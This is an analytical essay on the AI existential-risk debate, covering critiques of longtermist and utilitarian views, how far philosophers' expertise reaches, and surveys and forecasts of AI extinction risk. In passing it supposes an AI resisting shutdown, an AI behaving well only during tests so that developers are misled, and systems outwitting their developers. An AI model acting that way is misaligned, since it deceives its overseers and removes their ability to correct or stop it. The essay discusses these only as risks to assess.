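Swoboda and colleagues wrote their article because they thought that critics of the existential-risk debate appeared often in the media, but that hardly any scholarly work developed their position rigorously. They name Müller and Cannon as an exception. Gallow, Thorstad, and Landgrebe and Smith have also published detailed criticism, so there is more of it than the article suggests. But most of this work attacks the premises about powerful AI. The claim that present harms should come first has been laid out step by step less often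 than the longtermist argument, at least in the debate that Swoboda and colleagues survey. They also set out to reconstruct popular arguments, not to interpret particular critics, so stronger versions of these arguments might survive their objections.

### The ideology critique

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the ideas behind the debate. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres calls the attempt to build "digital gods" antihumanist and compares it to twentieth-century eugenics. One example is the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, then added that he wanted technology to transform people into something radically different.

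Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related movements that includes transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Torres's *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) places "AI safety" in the same group. In Torres's view, people who warn about superintelligence and people who race to build it share a vision of the future and disagree mainly about how to reach it safely.

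Ord's and Greaves's definitions give this criticism some support, because they allow a future without humans to count as a success. Someone who wants her grandchildren to live and someone who wants intelligence to spread through the galaxy could both say they oppose existential risk.

But the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. Whether an AI system would kill everyone doesn't depend on whether the people who predicted it were transhumanists. Torres also doesn't treat the race to build superintelligence as harmless. Torres's critique is more useful for deciding whose values should guide policy than for estimating the risk.

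### Utilitarians at AI companies

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar accusation from within the movement to prevent extinction. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks 2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it.

Utilitarians hold that we should maximise total wellbeing, whoever has it. Suppose a utilitarian gives a value of 100 to a future run by humans and 1,000 to one full of happier AI systems. A project with a 20% chance of producing the AI future and an 80% chance of leaving nothing of value has an expected value of 200, so she should prefer it to a guaranteed human future. *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, gives an older example of the same difficulty, in which a society satisfies one very greedy person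 by keeping everyone else close to starvation. The essay argues that AI will make such flaws more glaring.

The longtermist argument is open to this problem because it counts lives that don't exist yet. If it doesn't matter when someone lives, a utilitarian will ask why it matters whether they are human. The premises used to argue that human extinction is uniquely bad can then also make it seem acceptable for non-humans to replace humans.

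Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that their movement is almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing, or might suffer. Another reply was that even someone who wants happy AI successors must solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of wellbeing. These are good reasons for utilitarians to be cautious today, but they would be weaker if researchers became confident that AI systems could be happy and that developers could make them so.

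The forum's participants also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartial ethics because he dislikes its conclusions, as slave owners might have done. His alternative, *Eigenism* (Hendrycks 2026), treats identity as a pattern of information that different beings can share to different degrees, and has each agent weigh the wellbeing of others differently. A critic on the forum worried that this would justify favouring one's own gender or nation, but noted that Hendrycks denies it supports racism. Giving humans extra weight protects them from replacement, but it is hard to do this without also permitting other kinds of favouritism.

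Some people at AI companies may be willing to accept human extinction for the sake of happier machines, but it is unclear how many would or whether such views influence decisions about safety. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that some in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans, although the post doesn't rule out both surviving.

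In *‘Suicidal Compassion’* (2026), the journalist Aaron Sibarium applies Hendrycks's phrase to Carlsmith, who now helps write the document that Anthropic uses to train its model's values. Sibarium quotes a blog post from May 2025 in which Carlsmith argued that AI systems might soon be conscious and that treating them as property could be a grave wrong. A brief search found no reply from Carlsmith or any other named employee of an AI company. The post doesn't commit Carlsmith to utilitarianism, since one can think that a being has rights without wanting to maximise total happiness. He also wrote it before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). In 2021 he was 95% sure that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to whether humans stay in control.

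## Which parts of the question philosophers are trained to judge

Philosophers spend years studying ethical questions, but few philosophy degrees teach technological forecasting. The case for concern about AI involves both. Carlsmith, for example, argues that treating conscious AI systems as property would be wrong, and he also gives a 65% chance that powerful, goal-directed AI systems will be feasible and affordable by 2070. A philosopher's opinion therefore deserves more weight on some parts of the case than on others.

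### Four kinds of question

Suppose someone predicts that by 2040 a company will have an AI system that maximises its profits, that the system will resist being switched off, and that humanity will permanently lose control of the economy to it, which would be a catastrophe. To assess this prediction, we would have to answer at least four kinds of question:

- Conceptual: if a system keeps choosing actions that raise profits, does it have a goal?
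- Inferential: if profit is its goal, does it follow that it will resist being switched off?
- Empirical: will such a system exist by 2040, and what will it do when an engineer tries to switch it off?
- Normative: if the system ran the economy well and nobody went hungry, would the loss of control still be a catastrophe?

Philosophical training helps most with judging whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. A system with the goal of making a profit has a reason to avoid being switched off, but it may have a stronger reason to comply, for instance if a public fight with its owners would drive away customers. So it doesn't follow from the first reason that the system will resist. A philosopher can notice this gap without understanding neural networks. But if an argument relies on a theorem, a mathematician may be better at finding the gap.

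Training also helps with conceptual questions, such as whether "intelligence" has two senses in the case for concern, as Müller and Cannon claim. But we can't work out how a machine will behave from a definition. Searle and Häggström disagree about whether a computer could have real desires, and Häggström argues that it could kill people either way.

Philosophers know what each view on a normative question implies and which objections it faces. But they disagree about the answers, so a layperson who wanted to defer to them on whether merely possible people count morally would have to choose which philosophers to believe.

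Philosophical training does little to help answer the empirical questions. Some philosophers have read a great deal about machine learning, but their knowledge comes from that reading, not from their training in philosophy. Engineers know much more about how current systems behave, although they too have to extrapolate to predict how far more capable ones would behave.

Carlsmith's six premises show how much his estimate of the risk depends on empirical questions. The sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is mostly normative. His reviewers gave it between 80% and 98%, and using those two figures in his calculation gives an overall risk of 4.3% or 5.3%. The first premise, that the relevant AI systems will be feasible by 2070, is empirical. The four philosophers who reviewed his report gave it between 10% and 75%, which would make the overall risk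 0.8% or 5.9%.

### Knowing a field and knowing its arguments

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a field than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. He distinguishes a field's primary questions from secondary ones about the existing evidence and how prominent researchers interpret it. In the debate about AI, the primary question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Secondary questions include what Bostrom argued and how Thorstad replied. Goldman allows that someone who knows only the answers to secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense.

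Philosophers who work on AI risk are experts in this weak sense. Nobody knows whether any of them are experts in the strong sense, because it isn't yet possible to check who has the most true beliefs about the primary question. The same is true of computer scientists.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans similarly distinguish interactional expertise, which lets people hold an informed conversation with a field's practitioners, from contributory expertise, which lets them do the work themselves. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on their book, also describes less demanding kinds of knowledge. "Beer-mat knowledge" consists of facts short enough to fit on a coaster, such as how a bishop moves, and knowing them isn't enough to make someone a chess player. "Primary source knowledge" comes from reading a field's literature, possibly without knowing which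 parts matter to its practitioners.

Reading fifty papers on reinforcement learning may give a philosopher only primary source knowledge. A philosopher who also talks to engineers every week may know which of those papers the engineers no longer believe, and so have interactional expertise. Carlsmith's work on the values of Anthropic's model contributes to building one part of an AI system.

Formal qualifications don't determine who can contribute. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers had no scientific training, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. Collins and Evans count this knowledge as contributory expertise. They also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their specialism. By that standard, an engineer who designs computer chips may have no more authority than a philosopher on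 how a trained system acquires goals.

An American Scientist review of their book objects that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant, but works less well when several compete. The objection applies to AI risk, which involves computer science, economics, politics and philosophy. Someone could contribute to one of these fields and still be a layperson on the rest of the argument.

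### Goldman's five sources of evidence, applied to Carlsmith

Goldman wants to know how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the qualifications they have earned
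4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Carlsmith and Thorstad are a good test case, since their estimates of the risk are so far apart.

A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but can see how the expert handles objections. Goldman thinks an expert who rebuts every objection probably knows more than one who leaves them unanswered. Carlsmith does well by this measure. He published his critics' reviews, including Thorstad's, and redid his estimate to answer the charge that it committed the multiple-stage fallacy. But Thorstad has also answered his opponents at length. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect skill in debate instead of knowledge, and philosophers constantly practise answering objections.

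Laypeople could also try to settle the dispute themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later article on Goldman's question, describes this as extremely unpromising, because experts have training that laypeople lack. It is less hopeless for AI risk than for chemistry, since anyone can assess parts of the argument. A layperson can check that Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to about 5%, or ask why an AI system that did a trillion dollars of damage would go on to take over the world.

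Agreement from other experts is evidence only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman makes this precise with a condition on two experts, X and Y, and a claim H. Y's agreement adds to the evidence that X's belief already provides only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose Carlsmith believes that the risk is too high to ignore, and a colleague would agree with him 80% of the time whether or not he is right. Her agreement is then no evidence for his view. If she would instead agree 80% of the time when he is right and only 40% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that he is right.

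Levinstein, Tarsney and Wallace all put the risk at 2% or more after reading Carlsmith's draft. They might all have missed the same flaw in it, but they judged its individual premises very differently, so they were clearly not just copying him. Goldman counts agreement reached through this kind of critical assessment as partly independent, even when one expert learned the argument from another.

Qualifications are weaker evidence. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in philosophy therefore shows that other philosophers think someone argues well and knows the literature, not that the person can predict what AI systems will do.

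Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can influence conclusions. Among studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Carlsmith wrote his report for a foundation that was already funding work on AI risk, and he now works for an AI company. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether his estimate is wrong, or in which direction. Thorstad's estimate was less likely to please funders of AI safety research, but someone known as a critic also has a reputation to protect. Goldman thinks it is harder for outsiders to detect a bias shared by a whole research community than one person's financial interest.

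He thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A layperson can therefore learn to trust astronomers without learning astronomy. Carlsmith's main forecast gives the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and if one happens, people may be unable to compare forecasters' track records.

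Some of his premises can be tested sooner. The competition to sell AI agents is already evidence for his answer on incentives over Thorstad's, even if those agents still lack some of the abilities he had in mind. But this is one yes-or-no question, and people often get such questions right by luck. Goldman is more impressed when someone succeeds at a problem with many possible wrong answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the Moon. Nothing has yet settled the two philosophers' larger disagreements about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop the damage.

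### Experiments on philosophers' judgement

Philosophers often support their views with intuitions about imaginary cases. Someone might ask whether it would be a loss if happy AI systems replaced humanity, and treat the immediate answer "yes" as evidence. Experiments have found that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases can depend on irrelevant details. Some philosophers replied that trained philosophers might do better, which is called the "expertise defence". Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) explains its history. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and less sensitive to irrelevant factors.

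In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by switching the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man in front of it. People tend to judge switching more harshly if they have just read about pushing. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other groups.

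The order of the cases even affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order.

In 2015, the same researchers tried to find conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases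 affected them just as much.

Across both groups, 24% of those who read about switching first gave switching and pushing the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who read about pushing first. The order did not clearly affect philosophers less than other academics. Professors who specialised in ethics were no less affected. Of these, 26% rated the paired cases the same when switching came first and 56% when pushing came first, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The difference between ethicists and the other philosophers may be due to chance.

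The wording of a case mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another would have a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. In scenarios like this, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, but 79% chose it when equivalent options were worded in terms of deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Philosophers may therefore answer questions about AI differently depending on whether they are asked about humanity's survival or its extinction.

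Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that Jonathan Weinberg and others had already argued that such effects would be a problem for optimists like Timothy Williamson, who defend philosophers' expertise in judging cases. One possible reply comes from the psychologist David Mandel, who suggests that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case it could be rational to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman respond that the wording should then have affected answers to the second scenario participants read as much as answers to the first, but it affected them less.

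A better reply is that philosophers spend months revising an article and answering objections before they publish it, so a 15-second delay poorly imitates how they work. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases no longer had a clear effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% in one order and 62% in the other), which suggests that their general views may be more stable than their reactions to cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that the order would have changed the mind of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous. But they found no level of expertise at which the effects on judgments about particular cases became smaller.

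Other research suggests that philosophers' reasoning is more reliable than their intuitions. One study found that philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of simple problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Another study found that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. People who already reason well may choose philosophy, so these results don't show that philosophical training improves reasoning. The results still give a reason to take philosophers seriously when they say that an argument about AI is invalid, but less reason to trust their immediate sense of whether its conclusion would be bad.

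Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts in general are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. A programmer's intuition about extinction is therefore no more trustworthy than an ethicist's.

### When intuition becomes reliable

Some experts have excellent intuitions. Neonatal intensive care nurses, for example, can detect a dangerous infection in a baby before blood tests confirm it. The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying such successes, while Daniel Kahneman was best known for studying errors of intuition. In 2009 they worked out together when to trust professionals' intuitions.

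Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give two main conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who judges whether a patient has an infection meets both, because infections produce early signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. Someone who predicts political events decades ahead meets neither condition, and Kahneman and Klein think that history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead.

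Existential risk from AI doesn't meet the conditions either. No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody has been able to learn which signs come before one. Feedback could take decades, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to learn from it. A philosopher who feels sure that superintelligence would be fatal, or harmless, has had no chance to train that intuition.

Engineers get quick feedback on whether a program runs or a model passes a test, so they may have good intuitions about both. But their skill with today's systems may not extend to systems that could outwit their developers. Kahneman and Klein stress that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Confidence doesn't show where a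 person's skill ends, since people can feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined their tongues without washing his hands in between. An AI system that behaved well only during tests would mislead its developers in a similar way, because each test it passed would make them more confident in a method that didn't work.

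Even accurate feedback may be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose companies release 100 powerful AI systems without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would still have been a 37% chance of avoiding one. People could easily mistake that record for proof of safety, even though a 1% risk per release would be alarming.

These conditions apply to intuition, not to every kind of judgement. An engineer can calculate whether a new bridge will stand before anyone drives across it, because the relevant physics has been tested many times. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how advanced AI systems acquire goals. Forecasting tournaments can supply some of the missing feedback, but only on questions that resolve within a few years.

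### Good critics and fluent amateurs

Philosophers shaped many of the concepts in the debate, including existential risk, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, so the case for listening to them doesn't depend on their intuitions. The idea of an intelligence explosion, however, came from Good, a statistician. Introducing a concept also doesn't make someone an authority on whether it applies to the world.

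Philosophers have also found gaps in technical arguments, as Thorstad did when he examined the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues. Häggström, a mathematician, exposed a weakness in an argument about intelligence by two philosophers, Müller and Cannon.

Philosophers' skill at inventing counterexamples could also be useful inside AI companies. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. A philosopher could suggest ways a safety test might give a false result, and engineers could check whether any were realistic.

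The main case against relying on philosophers is that people can mistake skill in argument for knowledge of AI. Someone can explain instrumental convergence clearly and answer every objection while knowing very little about how companies train AI systems, and most listeners couldn't tell. Even a careful philosopher can misjudge the engineering, as Wallace did in doubting that developers would instil goals through training data.

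One protection against this is to refuse questions outside one's field, as Kahneman and Klein say weather forecasters and engineers usually do. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere tried to do this in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might soon kill everyone. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere 2026), he declines to calculate the odds because he lacks access to the companies and the technical expertise, and says he will keep to philosophy.

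LaBossiere argues that people in the AI industry who warn of catastrophe are either lying, right or sincerely mistaken. If they are right that there is a decent chance of catastrophe, others should stop them, just as a neighbourhood should stop a man whose project might blow up the street. He rejects the excuse that someone else would build the technology anyway, since humanity could stop everyone. If the warnings are mistaken but nobody can be sure of that, he thinks it would still make sense to stop the work.

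This argument is mostly about ethics and logic, so it is within his competence. It can also persuade people who disagree about the exact risk. But it still needs some estimate of the risk, because a "decent chance" could mean 5% or one in a thousand, and few people would halt a valuable technology over a risk of one in five million. Whether humanity could stop every developer is a political question.

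LaBossiere also goes further than he said he would. He suspects that the warnings are a rhetorical move that helps companies keep out competitors, and he doubts that AI could kill everyone, since a few people would probably survive. His training as a philosopher gives him no special authority on companies' motives or on forecasts of this kind. Even if a few people did survive, it would still be an existential catastrophe if they could never rebuild civilisation.

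## How well experts, forecasters and philosophers have predicted AI

Philosophers may have no special authority on forecasts about AI, but the researchers who build AI systems and people with a record of accurate predictions might. In the largest recent poll on extinction, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In another large poll, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most. Both results can be accurate, because a researcher can give such an outcome a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

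### Polls of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes this as the largest survey of its kind. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

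AI Impacts ran its next poll in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

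The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. About three-quarters of respondents therefore gave 1% or more, which is at least ten times the one-in-a-thousand risk that many people would want society to act on. So most respondents agree that the risk is too high to ignore, though they disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. The commentator Richard Hanania overstates the disagreement in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* when he takes this range to show that "the field can't agree on anything".

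They also disagree about what to do. When asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. The 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were also divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

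The results of the 2024 poll were more than 18 months old when they were published, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article from SMARTmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of three such companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, since people with something to say were more likely to take part.

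A newer poll is too small to support firm conclusions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. In the same poll, 49% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and only 10% expected an extremely bad one. These findings are compatible, since someone can find a major risk plausible and still expect a good outcome.

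### Concern and familiarity with the arguments

Many AI researchers haven't studied the case for concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety.

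Nearly everyone knew the basic terms from machine learning, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. The two figures don't match, but by either one, most respondents knew little about one of the main arguments for AI risk. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about AI safety.

Field concludes that better communication should start by explaining the basic concepts, which would make sense if learning the arguments causes people to worry. But people who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. The safety researchers in the sample came mostly from a fellowship on the subject. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they know less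 about how AI systems work.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and can always be switched off. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups disagree partly about questions that also divide philosophers, such as whether a system without consciousness can have goals, so a researcher's technical skill may not help much in answering them.

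In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They may think that the danger deserves serious work but that some people exaggerate it. A philosopher who puts the risk at 1% holds roughly the same position.

### Why polls give such different pictures

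University College London asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, behind malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Ananya Karanam argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that AI researchers' concerns are much more immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

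The survey supports that claim about what researchers mention first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may still name misinformation, because she already sees it every day. A further 4.0% of the answers were about keeping AI aligned or under control, 2.0% about advanced AI and 1.0% about disempowerment. Adding these to the 3.4% gives roughly 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell under more than one heading.

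The AI Impacts poll of 2024 had a similar result. Besides giving probabilities, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. So even in a poll where the median estimate of existential risk was 10%, it was not most respondents' main concern.

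Estimates of risk also depend on how bad an outcome has to be to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously, saw how others reasoned, and then revised their ratings. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and he considered even that much damage very far from the end of human control.

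| Poll | Replies | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 2,052 | The same | Median 10% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agreed |
| UCL | 3,718 sorted | What worries them most | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 | Probability of a catastrophe within five years, for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks |
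| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 64% said very or somewhat plausible |

People who quote these results often misstate the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view in the AI Impacts poll as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which some people might survive. AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote comments about other outcomes, which suggests that extinction's share may be small.

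Wording can have a large effect even on forecasts that don't involve catastrophe. In the 2024 poll, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about the possibility of automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. AI Impacts doesn't know the reason, although differences between the definitions may account for part of it.

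### Objections to the wording, and the reply

Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 poll because of its framing, also told Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will build a machine able to outperform people at every task. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

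AI Impacts answers many such criticisms in its *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the later questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

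This is good evidence that the 5% didn't come from a small group of alarmed researchers. One version of the question also specified a cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI, which partly answers van Erven. None of the three versions about extinction or disempowerment required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so Dietterich's complaint doesn't apply to them.

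The reply is less convincing about people who didn't respond. In 2024, 10% of those invited responded, so the share of all invitees who would give a probability of at least 10% could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The direction of any bias is unclear. People worried about AI may be more likely to respond, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. In an extreme case of self-selection, the median audience member at a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at around 50% before the event began.

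UCL's survey has the same problem. AI Impacts, which calls it the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, puts its response rate at 4%. Neither poll can show what AI researchers as a whole believe.

People who aren't used to small probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Ezra Karger and colleagues tested this in 2023. They gave some participants the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages.

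AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, and that nobody has repeated the experiment. These points are reasonable, but an effect of that size makes a poll's median weak evidence of a settled belief. AI Impacts could easily give the lightning example to a random part of its next sample and see whether AI researchers react the same way.

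### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Superforecasters are people whose predictions have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. They may know less about AI than engineers do, but they have practice at expressing uncertainty in numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought superforecasters and specialists together in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The specialists gave higher probabilities of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and debate did little to narrow the gap.

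IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament's participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, but gives no separate figures for the two groups. The number also isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 10%, since it covers only extinction, and only up to 2100.

If each side had lacked information that the other had, debate should have brought them closer. A lasting gap suggests that they started from different assumptions about, for instance, how often predictions of disaster come true. A superforecaster may begin with the long record of failed predictions that the world would end, while a specialist may think that record is irrelevant to a technology that could outwit people. Philosophers could help by making such assumptions explicit, but they have no method for deciding between them that both sides would accept.

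The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, calls the institute's polls the best attempt of this kind that the writers know of, because participants make specific predictions and the institute then measures their accuracy. Several recent questions concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

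In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Task length would have to double about every seven months to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, it would exceed six hours by then.

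On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. METR estimated that the model could complete half of all tasks that take an expert at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above that length unreliable. The forecasting question also used a stricter standard of 80% rather than 50%. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

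The superforecasters did no worse than the experts on this question, so technical knowledge didn't give the experts an obvious advantage, even though the question was about software. On a related question, the superforecasters expected faster progress. They gave an even chance that an AI system would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts gave the same odds for 2030 and the public for 2037.

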